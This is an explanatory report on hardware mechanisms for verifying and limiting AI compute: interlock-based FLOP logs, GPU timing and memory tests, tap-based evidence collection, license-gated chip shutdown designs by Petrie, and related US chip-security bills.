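An accelerator might misreport its own activity. But the thousands of chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, and every result an accelerator sends or receives must pass through the interlock. The guarantee processor can therefore record which chips contributed to a piece of work without knowing anything about their internal circuits. This should also make the design easier to adapt to new accelerators, since their makers would have to share less information.

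An interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is much heavier close to the arithmetic circuits. On an H100, up to about 3 terabytes per second move between the processor and its memory, 900 gigabytes over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations. Encrypting all the memory traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network connection.

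These figures favor the network card, but on a standard server the card isn't the only way into an accelerator. The host sends work over another route, and neighboring accelerators exchange data over NVLink. An interlock in the network card would have to treat everything behind it as a single unit, enclosed by physical barriers. Large cloud companies also have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

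### Counting operations across many chips

Adding up chip totals doesn't show how much computation went into a particular model. A developer could claim that 80% of its data center is answering users' questions while all of it trains one model. It could also describe the stages of one large training run as several unrelated runs. Petrie and Aarne's main example tries to prevent this by counting every floating-point operation (FLOP) that could have influenced a piece of data:

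1. The operator turns each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its own count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock updates its count.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists the count for every source that could have influenced the data.
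5. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
6. When data leaves the system, it can carry a signed certificate containing the log.

Separate entries prevent double counting when, for example, accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

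| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's log now adds up to the correct total of 3,000. If each interlock kept only one number, B would return a total of 3,000, and A would add it to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

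Each accelerator's entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because accelerators typically exchange gigabytes at a time, but a one-megabyte message would carry a log 30 times its size. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of counts if necessary.

If an interlock streams a message and sends the log before the end of the data, the accelerator could then do more work that affects the rest of the message. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to its count in advance and halts the message if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. The resulting error doesn't build up, because the receiving interlock keeps the higher count for each source instead of adding the counts together.

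The protocol must also handle outside data. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back as "external data" with no recorded history. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock log a hash of everything that enters. An auditor could then inspect the data and vouch for its origin, or the system could accept only data whose hash was recorded some time earlier.

With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. (Ten runs would have only nine waits between them, so the minimum is 27 months, which is still a long time in AI development.) For jobs running side by side, they think a delay of a few seconds might be enough. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the log recorded the total.

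The weak point is each interlock's count of the operations its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get this count, perhaps from performance counters, the programs the accelerator runs or its power use. If it relies on the accelerator's counters, then those counters and their firmware are back in the TCB. A false counter would make the total wrong but would not affect the record of which chips exchanged data.

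A cautious verifier could avoid relying on the counters by assuming that each chip worked at peak speed whenever it was on. An H100 would then be counted as performing about 7.1 × 10^18 operations an hour. This would overstate the work of a chip that spent much of its time waiting, but the verifier would have to trust only a clock and the chip's maximum speed.

Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that their log can miss work an accelerator does on messages it never sends. If a chip generates thousands of failed training examples and discards them, that work may not appear in the finished model's log.

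### Inferring use from timing and memory

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signs of use that don't depend on a trusted counter or a key inside the GPU. They gave timed tasks to two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100, and examined how the response times changed when the chip was also running a language model.

| Task | What it puts under pressure | GPU | Result |
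|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Memory and general-purpose circuits | T4 | Times varied widely by chance, but a larger language model caused longer delays |
| Square a number repeatedly, with each step depending on the last | General-purpose circuits | T4 | Times were much more predictable and shifted when language models ran |
| Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
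| Hash data from a 60-gigabyte block stored in the GPU's memory | GPU memory | H100 | Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory |

The memory test has the clearest result. The tester fills most of the GPU's memory with random data, then sends a question at an unpredictable time (within two minutes in the experiments). An operator that has moved the data out to make room for a large model will answer late. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters, part of the test data spilled into the host's memory and the delay was visible.

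The method's accuracy in practice is unknown. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for deciding that a GPU is busy and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so a regulator couldn't say how often an honest operator would fail the tests. The tests also don't count operations, so they can't show whether a chip did 300 units of work or 900.

The tasks also burden the operator in different ways. The first three run continuously, using power and slowing the operator's own work. The memory test had little effect on power or speed, but it uses 60 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory on a standard 80-gigabyte H100. A chip that has to keep that much memory free for tests can't do the job its owner probably bought it for.

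Monfared and colleagues aim to handle the hardest case, in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy, but in their hash-search and squaring experiments, a program on the host sent out the tasks and measured the response times. An operator that controlled the host could change the program to report false times. The researchers also ran the memory test remotely, which is closer to what a regulator would need, but a real deployment would require both a clock and a tester outside the operator's control.

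The tests also accept answers from another GPU of the same model, which is a serious gap for a usage report because an operator could keep idle H100s to answer for busy ones. If each chip had to store a different 60-gigabyte block, the operator would need a spare for every busy chip, since an 80-gigabyte H100 has room for only one block. Cheating would then be expensive but still possible. For now, the tests are better suited to cross-checking a signed meter, for example when a chip reports almost no work but keeps failing the memory test.

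### Collecting evidence without a chip that both sides trust

A guarantee processor helps two rival states only if both trust it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, doubts they could. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

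The draft therefore lets each side rely on its own hardware and separates the collection of evidence from its evaluation:

1. Taps on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it. The taps are fixed circuits, with no software to attack.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter in the fiber gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
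3. The operator keeps the original traffic or a way to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into an isolated evaluation system inside its own facility.
5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the work and check it against the rules.
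6. A short verdict leaves the system only if all of them agree.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but repeating the work gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate.

Evaluation is the complicated part, because repeating a large model's work takes powerful chips and millions of lines of software. Cankaya keeps these out of the TCB by dividing the job between two devices. A fast, untrusted machine repeats the work from the inputs without seeing the operator's claimed answer, and a tiny trusted device then compares the two answers. The untrusted machine can't fake a match because it doesn't know the claimed answer. As evidence that the trusted device can be small, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an earlier research project whose checking device took 3,543 lines of hardware code.

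Both sides still have to agree on some parts, such as the fiber splitters, the one-way links and the physical barriers around the equipment. These contain no digital logic, and inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope because it is essentially two strands of glass fused together.

Checking a random sample limits the verifier's work. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, however large the data center is. The operator might eventually replace the evaluation system with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. One published test took 803 seconds on an A100 to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. On that basis, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs working for a day could rule out violations in more than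 0.028% of the requests handled by a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same result.

The design produces evidence about individual jobs, and Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOPs would not be enough to prevent secret AI development. The same records could still be used to calculate totals. The verifier could estimate how much computing capacity the recorded jobs required and compare it with how much the hardware could have provided, though the draft only sketches this step.

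Cankaya publishes the design as a proposal for experts to correct and lists many open questions. One is whether the operator can explain all the traffic that leaves its servers, much of which has nothing to do with training or answering requests. Unexplained traffic could hide the results of secret work. An operator might also bypass the taps by sending signals by radio or over power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them.

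Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. A few hundred accelerators serving users can form a closed group with taps only at its edge. A training run may span the whole cluster, so the verifier would need either a much larger perimeter or taps on the very fast internal network. Engineers are still studying whether simple fiber splitters work well enough on that network.

It is also unclear how the two sides would tell cheating from a technical fault when a check fails. Cankaya calls the draft's threat model underdeveloped and leaves open where the verifier's equipment would be. The design assumes continuous physical monitoring of the site, which a hostile operator would first have to accept.

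### Chips and work that the reports miss

Even a perfect meter can't reveal undeclared chips. One way to find them is a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023. If an operator declared 1,000 chips but the registry listed 1,500 in its possession, the regulator could ask about the other 500. The registry wouldn't help with smuggled chips unless someone noticed that they had left their registered owner.

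Power readings could expose undeclared chips at a declared site. A thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips, at up to 1,200 watts each, draw at most 1.2 megawatts. If the site uses 1.8 megawatts, the operator has to attribute the other 0.6 megawatts to cooling, host processors and other equipment. A meter at the declared site can't detect chips in a different building.

Interlocks could prevent undeclared chips from joining a declared cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator declares which chips will communicate, and each guarantee processor sends its encryption key only to approved chips, so an unapproved chip couldn't read the traffic. This control wouldn't cover a separate cluster built entirely from undeclared chips, although that cluster's results would count as external data if the operator brought them into the declared cluster.

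Even if every chip is declared, the totals can be wrong. If one operator sells a chip to another on 15 March, both might report its work for the whole month, or neither might. To prevent this, the registry has to record the chip's running total on the day of the sale. If a chip fails before its next report, the record of its work since the last report may be lost. And if a chip and its network card both report the same 900 units, adding the two figures counts the work twice and gives 1,800.

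A developer could also divide a training run among three cloud companies. If each part took 4 × 10^25 operations, the whole run would take 1.2 × 10^26, but no company's records would show a run above 10^26. To count the whole run, someone would have to combine the three companies' records for that developer, or a flexHEG log would have to travel with the model from one company to the next.

The opposite mistake can happen when models share a base model. Suppose a developer uses 600 units of compute on a base model, then 100 on one specialized version and 150 on another. The totals for the two finished models, 700 and 750 units, add up to 1,450, although the chips did only 850 units of work. Detailed logs would list the same 600 units under both models, so the verifier could count them once. If the meters on the developer's chips show 1,000 units in total, the developer still has to explain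 the other 150.

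## Placing the shutdown control

A shutdown control needs a usage meter, a check that compares the reading with a limit, and a circuit that stops the chip at the limit. An operator who gets around any of these can keep the chip running. Two designs by James Petrie put these parts in very different places. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) puts the check in firmware that existing chips might be able to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves it into thousands of tiny circuits spread across a future chip.

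### Why permission has to run out

The chips a government most wants to stop may be the hardest to reach. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. Both designs therefore deny by default, which the 2025 paper calls a *deadman's switch*.

In January 2024, CNAS and the RAND Corporation, another US research organization, described this arrangement for AI chips and called it *offline licensing*. The chip needs no network connection. At an isolated data center, staff can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the authorizer from another computer, and load the licenses it sends back.

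In both designs, permission runs out with use, not on a set date. With the 2024 design, an operator could store an unused license in March and load it in September. With the 2025 design, a chip could sit idle for months without losing its allowance, as long as the power stayed on. Both designs can therefore limit how much more work a chip does without a new license, but neither can guarantee that it stops by a given date. A fixed end date would require a clock that the operator can't stop or set back, and that clock would be part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

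### A license check in firmware

The 2024 design is meant to reach chips that customers already own. Each license is a small signed file with the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. The chip goes through these steps:

1. Secure boot checks that the chip's designer signed the firmware and that the version isn't too old.
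2. The firmware looks for a stored license. It checks the authorizer's signature, the chip's identity and whether the allowance is a sensible number. The license number must also be higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. If no license passes, the chip requests one and does no computing until it arrives.
4. If a license passes, the firmware records its number in protected memory and adds its cycles to the allowance.
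5. The allowance falls as the chip records clock cycles.
6. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The check is part of start-up rather than a dynamic launch because an operator without a license could choose not to start one. The return from step 6 to step 2 also covers a chip that never restarts.

| Part of the TCB | Its job | What the operator gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback counter | Keep out altered firmware and old versions without the check | A chip that never looks for a license |
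| Firmware | Checks licenses and keeps the allowance | A way to unlock every chip with the same flaw |
| Protected memory | Holds the chip's identity and the record of used licenses | One license that works repeatedly or on many chips |
| Meter | Counts cycles | A license that lasts too long |
| Halting path | Stops the chip at zero | A chip that keeps working with no allowance |
| Designer's firmware key | Signs approved firmware | Firmware without the check, if the key leaks |
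| Authorizer's license key | Signs approved licenses | Unlimited licenses, if the key leaks |

The driver isn't in the table because it only carries licenses to the chip. The chip checks licenses with the authorizer's public key, which is part of the firmware file. Anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key with their own, so the designer could override the authorizer even without a formal role in licensing.

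The halting path is the least developed part of the design. Petrie says its protection will depend on the chip, and warns that an operator may find ways to use the chip that avoid the comparison between meter and allowance. One suggested defense is to tie the comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to turn off. Another is to use several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree.

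A firmware flaw would be hard to fix. The designer could release a corrected version, but an operator who wanted to use the flaw wouldn't install it. Withholding licenses wouldn't pressure that operator to install it either, because the flaw would let its chips run without licenses.

Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 already has the security features the design needs. The brief, which covers the H100 NVL, attributes secure boot and rollback protection to the CEC, an external controller that Gu and colleagues say is on only some boards. If the CEC held the record of used licenses, an operator might be able to remove the record by replacing the CEC. An auditor would therefore need to know which component holds the record and how much space is left for it.

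### How quickly permission can lapse

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. It would last 5.8 days at 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles per second) and 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz.

The authorizer could choose a smaller number, but the memory for used licenses limits how many it can issue. An operator who can rewrite that memory can erase the record and reuse an old license. Petrie therefore suggests *eFuses*, bits that the chip can change only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one bit and 100 bits have to cover five years, each license must last about 18 days. With 10 bits, each would have to last six months.

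These figures assume that the chip never loses power. In this design, switching the chip off erases the remaining allowance, so the next start requires a new license and uses another bit. Even if each license allowed 18 days of work, a chip that restarted every ten days would use all 100 bits in 1,000 days, less than three years, and then couldn't record another license.

An 18-day license is short enough to make a smuggled chip a poor purchase, but in an emergency it could let chips keep running for up to 18 days. If 100,000 H100s had just loaded new licenses when the authorizer stopped issuing them, they could still do about 3.1 × 10^26 eight-bit operations at peak speed before the licenses expired. Even at a third of peak speed, they would reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order.

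Stockpiling licenses would make the delay longer. An operator with ten unused 18-day licenses for each chip could keep the chips running for six months. To prevent this, the authorizer could issue a new license only after the chip had attested that it had used the old ones.

Petrie also describes a version for chips without suitable memory. At start-up, the chip sends the authorizer a request with a new nonce and accepts only a license that matches that nonce, so it doesn't need a record of past licenses. This removes the limit on how many licenses a chip can use, but every restart requires an exchange with the authorizer. The 2025 design uses the same exchange in every part of the chip.

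### Security blocks throughout the chip

In the embedded design, each *security block* controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs for normal work, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. Each block has its own allowance and makes its own decision:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and its piece of logic doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
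3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the operator sends them to the authorizer.
4. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce it approves.
5. The block checks the license against its nonce and against a public key built into its wiring. If both checks succeed, it increases its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the logic stops until the block receives a new license.

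A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The rest of the block is small, so Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The blocks in this main version hold no secrets, because checking a license requires only the authorizer's public key. Reading every bit in a block would not enable someone to produce a license. A chip that signs usage reports, by contrast, has to keep a private key secret. Petrie suggests that blocks might later sign a record of the work they allow, but they would then need private keys and lose this advantage.

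The large number of blocks is meant to defeat an attacker who alters chips by hand. The main adversary in the paper is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which leaves at most $100,000 per chip. Petrie expects the project would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the logic beside them. If disabling each block took an hour, 5,000 blocks would take about seven months of nonstop work per chip.

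### Firmware and driver as messengers

In the 2024 design, firmware can unlock the chip by skipping the license check. In the embedded design, the firmware and the driver only carry nonces out and licenses in. If either of them loses a license, changes it, delivers an old one or sends one to the wrong block, the block's allowance doesn't increase, so they can stop the chip from working but can't authorize further use.

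This holds only if the firmware cannot interfere with the blocks in another way. On many accelerators, firmware also manages the power supply, and a sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a check. Petrie proposes varying the timing of checks from block to block and adding detectors that cancel the allowance after a disturbance. Unless such defenses work, firmware that can disturb the voltage is still in the trusted computing base (TCB).

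The chip's layout is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB). A program that used only circuits without blocks could run without a license, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every data or calculation path passes through several blocks. The verifier has to trust this audit, the chip's fabrication and the source of the random numbers.

A footnote in the paper estimates how many licenses the authorizer might issue, to show that random nonces won't repeat. It assumes two licenses per block per day for five years, with 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips. That comes to 3.65 × 10^12 licenses, but the footnote gives 36 × 10^12, which would fit the 10,000 blocks per chip used elsewhere in the paper. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old license is negligible either way, at about 10^-26 with the corrected figure and 10^-25 with the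 printed one.

Poor randomness would matter far more than this slip. If an attacker could tamper with the generator so that only 40 of the 128 bits were unpredictable, there would be about 1.1 × 10^12 possible nonces, fewer than the number of licenses already issued. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that don't need randomness.

Adding blocks also increases the traffic. Each block sends a 16-byte nonce, so 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes per renewal, close to the paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip, and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centers may object to this traffic because random-looking data could hide stolen information.

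The authorizer would also have to sign licenses much faster. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each and two renewals a day, it would sign about 23,000 licenses per second. With the firmware design and 18-day licenses, the same chips would need about 5,500 a day.

The paper also doesn't resolve the problem that a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. An operator with approval for 1,000 chips could leave some of them switched off and submit nonces from smuggled chips instead. The authorizer would still limit the total amount of work, but it wouldn't know which chips did it. Including a fixed identity number for each block in its nonces would solve this, because a license for one block wouldn't work on any other.

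### Mixing different kinds of block

If all the blocks had the same design, one flaw could unlock them all. Petrie therefore proposes building several kinds into each chip:

- **Blocks without random numbers** combine an identity number with a counter. For daily licenses over five years, the counter needs about 2,000 one-use bits per block.
- **Blocks without public-key signatures** share a secret key with the authorizer. They would still work if a quantum computer broke the signature method, but an attacker could try to extract their keys.
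- **Blocks without cryptography** share a long list of secret bits with the authorizer, and each license has to contain the particular bits that the block requests.

The paper's figures for the last kind are too optimistic. Each block has 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals 50 of them. After 100 licenses, an attacker could know half the bits. A typical request would then include 25 unknown bits, so Petrie calculates that guessing a license would take about 2^25 tries, or a year at one try per second.

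However, if the block chooses new bits for each try, some requests will include fewer unknown bits than average. The attacker knows each requested bit half the time and guesses correctly half of the remaining time, so the chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one try per second, that takes about 20 days on average. Just doubling the list to 20,000 bits would increase the average to about 500 years.

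### Comparing the two designs

| | License check in firmware | Embedded security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| TCB on the chip | Secure boot, rollback counter, firmware, protected memory, meter and halting path | Blocks, their sources of randomness and the layout that puts them on every path |
| TCB elsewhere | Chip design and fabrication, designer's firmware key, authorizer's key | Chip design and fabrication, layout audit, authorizer's key |
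| Untrusted messengers | Host and driver | Host, driver and firmware |
| Single points of failure | A firmware flaw, the halting path or either key | A flaw shared by all the blocks, or the authorizer's key |
| Repair after a flaw or leaked key | Firmware update, if the operator installs it | Mostly new chips |
| Shortest practical license | Days to months, depending on spare one-use bits | Half a day in the paper's example |
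| Readiness | Three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older chips |

The embedded design requires trusting far fewer things while the chip is running, but its mistakes are harder to correct. If the authorizer's private key leaked and the matching public key were stored in firmware, an update could replace the public key on chips whose operators cooperated. The embedded design puts the public key in the wiring, so licenses forged with the leaked key would work for the life of the chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so a leak would unlock only one batch.

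Using thousands of blocks also makes an accidental fault more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and stopping its logic, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such failure. Petrie expects that designers could control this risk with methods they already use for other circuits.

Neither design has a publicly known working prototype. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering, including the embedded blocks, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie estimated in 2024 that the firmware version could reach chips within a year. The engineering was fairly simple, but the estimate depended on a chip designer's cooperation, because an outsider can't sign firmware for an H100.

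Ansari also criticizes the embedded design for leaving its blocks exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeated it would have defeated the whole control. Petrie addresses the exposure by putting the security circuits right next to the logic they control, so that trying to alter a circuit would risk ruining the chip. Only tests on real chips could establish how often that would happen.

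### When the switch is the danger

An authorizer that can disable smugglers' chips can also disable an honest company's chips, for political reasons or by mistake. A saboteur could disable chips by blocking the delivery of licenses, without breaking any cryptography. Destroying every copy of the authorizer's private key would eventually disable all the chips that depended on it.

| Danger | Reply from the designs | What remains |
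|---|---|---|
| The authorizer refuses without good reason | Several independent parties share the decision | Any party whose signature is essential can still refuse |
| An attack or accident cuts off the authorizer | Licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup | Longer licenses also delay a justified shutdown |
| Someone destroys the keys | Encrypted backups in several places | Each extra copy gives a thief another target |
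| The blocks leak data or change results | Audits of the design and physical examination of sample chips | The operator has to trust the auditors and their sample |

Shorter licenses let the authorizer stop chips sooner in an emergency, but they also give honest operators less time before an outage of the authorizer's service stops their chips. With 12-hour licenses, 100,000 H100s could do at most 8.6 × 10^24 operations after the authorizer stopped renewing the licenses, about a thirty-sixth of the total with 18-day licenses. But if the authorizer's service failed for a day, all the chips would stop.

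Petrie recommends keeping chip companies out of licensing decisions because they have interests of their own, such as avoiding the bad publicity of turning a customer down. They could still distribute licenses that the authorizer had approved. This helps with everyday decisions, but the firmware design still carries a risk of vendor control because the company that signs the firmware can change the rules.

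The objection about foreign control is harder to answer. A country that imported licensed chips might depend on the exporting country for every renewal, and in a conflict the exporter could stop the importer's data centers by not renewing the licenses. If the importer could approve licenses alone, it could also license smuggled chips. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as possible authorizers but treats the choice as out of scope. A buyer might accept the dependence if it could not get chips otherwise, and Petrie suggests that licensing could allow sales that export controls now prohibit.

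In reply to the charge that governments are demanding backdoors, CAIS Action Fund, a US campaign group that supports chip tracking, argues that checking a chip's location by timing a signal would not create one, because a backdoor is hidden and the location software would be transparent and under the owner's control. A published licensing scheme could be just as transparent, but the owner couldn't control it, because its purpose is to stop a chip from running even when the owner wants it to, so its defenders have to argue that the power to stop chips is justified and limited.

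Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, is not a remote off switch in the chip, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

### The planned licensing bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, has wanted a shutdown control in US law since at least May 2025, when he planned a bill to make AI chips report their location and prevent them from starting without the proper export license. The bill would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described the start-up block as much harder to build than the location check. Foster answered that lawmakers could discuss the details with the chip makers.

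The Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced that month, was about location (Reuters, 2025). Foster is a co-sponsor. The bill would show where chips are but wouldn't disable any that smugglers had diverted, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called even these milder requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements but never said so in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

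In December 2026, Congress was considering whether to attach the Chip Security Act and other chip measures to the annual defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass at up to 65%. The bills described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* deal with tracking, congressional oversight of exports, chipmaking equipment and remote access, and none of them would make chips stop working without a license.

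The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, would instead require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The developer would operate the switch, so a shutdown would depend on whether it obeyed the order. A fine may persuade a company with assets in the US, but it would have little effect on a smuggler.

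Foster has announced a separate licensing bill for 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor and that each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. If a chip checked its license only when it went online, an operator could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline.

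## Keeping drivers and operator software outside the boundary

A driver that only carries licenses to a chip can stop the chip from working but can't authorize more work. Most of a server's software can stay outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for the same reason. Software can stay outside if it can do no worse than delay, drop or garble messages, and if the verifier treats late, missing or unreadable messages as non-compliance.

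An analyst applying this test has to consider everything the software can do to the chip as well as to the message. A driver that passes on signed usage reports might also be able to reset or pause the meter. It might even be able to get a genuine signature on a false report. If the chip uses its reporting key to sign any text the driver sends, the driver can write "300 units" itself and request a signature. The chip should therefore use that key to sign only reports it has filled in from its own meter.

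The verifier must also tolerate some accidental failures. Suppose it asks 100,000 chips for a report every day and the network loses one exchange in 1,000. About 100 chips would then look non-compliant each day. If the verifier retried each failed request up to twice and the losses were independent, it would expect one false alarm in about 10,000 days. A power cut that stopped every chip in a building from reporting would still need an explanation.

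If a chip's Monday usage report is lost, the running total in Tuesday's report still includes Monday's work. A lost location report leaves a gap, because Tuesday's location doesn't show where the chip was on Monday.

### Five kinds of operator software

An example is the claim "This chip did at most N units of work in March", supported by a total that the chip signs next to its counter.

The driver can stay outside the boundary if it can't change the meter, switch the chip into an unmetered mode or choose what the reporting key signs. It delivers the chip's firmware at start-up, but the chip checks the designer's signature on it.

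The hypervisor can show a virtual machine an imitation GPU or hide a real one. The verifier could detect either, because the imitation has no valid key and the hidden chip would be missing from the day's reports. But if the verifier wanted to know which customer did the work, the hypervisor would have to be inside the trust boundary, because it assigns GPUs to customers and the chip can't check customers' identities.

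The **board management controller** can restart the server, which does no harm if the meter's total survives a restart. It can also carry signed evidence. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes a controller that sends a component a 32-byte nonce and receives signed measurements. The controller would belong inside the boundary if it could change the accelerator's voltage or clock enough to make the meter miscount. A guarantee processor that replaced the controller would also belong inside. Petrie and Aarne list this replacement as one way to add such a processor to existing servers.

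The **scheduler** never handles the report. It can keep a chip busy or leave it idle, and the reported total will be right either way. But its records of individual jobs, such as "job 17 used 400 chips for six days", are unverified claims by the operator. To enforce a limit on individual training runs, a verifier has to trust those records or find other evidence of which chips worked together.

The monitoring agent can stay outside the trust boundary if it only forwards signed reports. Most agents also take their own readings, such as temperature or memory use, and the agent is inside the boundary for any claim that depends on those readings. A single message from an agent can therefore include both a signed total that the operator can't alter and a temperature reading that the operator could have changed.

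### Claims about what a model learned from

Some claims, such as "The developer trained this model only on dataset D, using program P," fail the test however the verifier handles missing messages. An accelerator carries out the instructions it receives and cannot check whether the numbers in its memory came from dataset D. The software that loads the data could substitute another dataset without delaying or garbling anything. The training program, its libraries and the system beneath them must therefore be inside the boundary, or the verifier must check their work another way.

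One option is to measure the drivers and operator software. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, this requires attestations from both the GPU and a confidential virtual machine on the host. Petrie and Aarne call software on the host the most straightforward route for outsiders, because it needs no change to the chip. In 2025, they described the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as working on credible records of how a model was trained, using the host's hardware to attest to the software.

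Auditors still have to examine the measured program. They can first compile the published source code themselves and check that the result has the same hash, so they don't have to trust the developer's build computers. They still have to trust the compiler and their own reading of the source code. Someone also has to look through the dataset.

The verifier could instead re-execute part of the training, as in the proof-of-training schemes that Ansari describes. The original software could then stay outside the boundary, but the verifier would need a lot of computing power. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^24 operations, which would occupy about 585 H100s for 30 days at a third of their peak eight-bit speed. The software on those machines would become part of the TCB unless the verifier could check their results with a smaller device, as Cankaya proposes.

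Any estimate of how much larger the TCB becomes depends on assumptions about the software. Suppose a separate metering processor runs 10,000 lines of firmware, slightly more than the seL4 kernel. A measured training environment includes an operating system, the driver, mathematical libraries, a training framework and the developer's own code, which could plausibly total 5 million lines. The boundary would then contain 500 times as much code. At the rate of the seL4 proof, a complete proof would take about 13 person-years for the meter and about 6,300 for the training environment. Even if engineers trimmed the environment to 1 million lines, it would be 100 times the size of the meter's firmware. If the meter shared a processor with the rest of the chip's management code, the difference would be smaller, but only because the meter's TCB would be larger.

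Developers also change training code far more often than chip designers change firmware. An auditor might review a few firmware versions a year, but a research team might edit its training program every day, and each edit produces a new hash.

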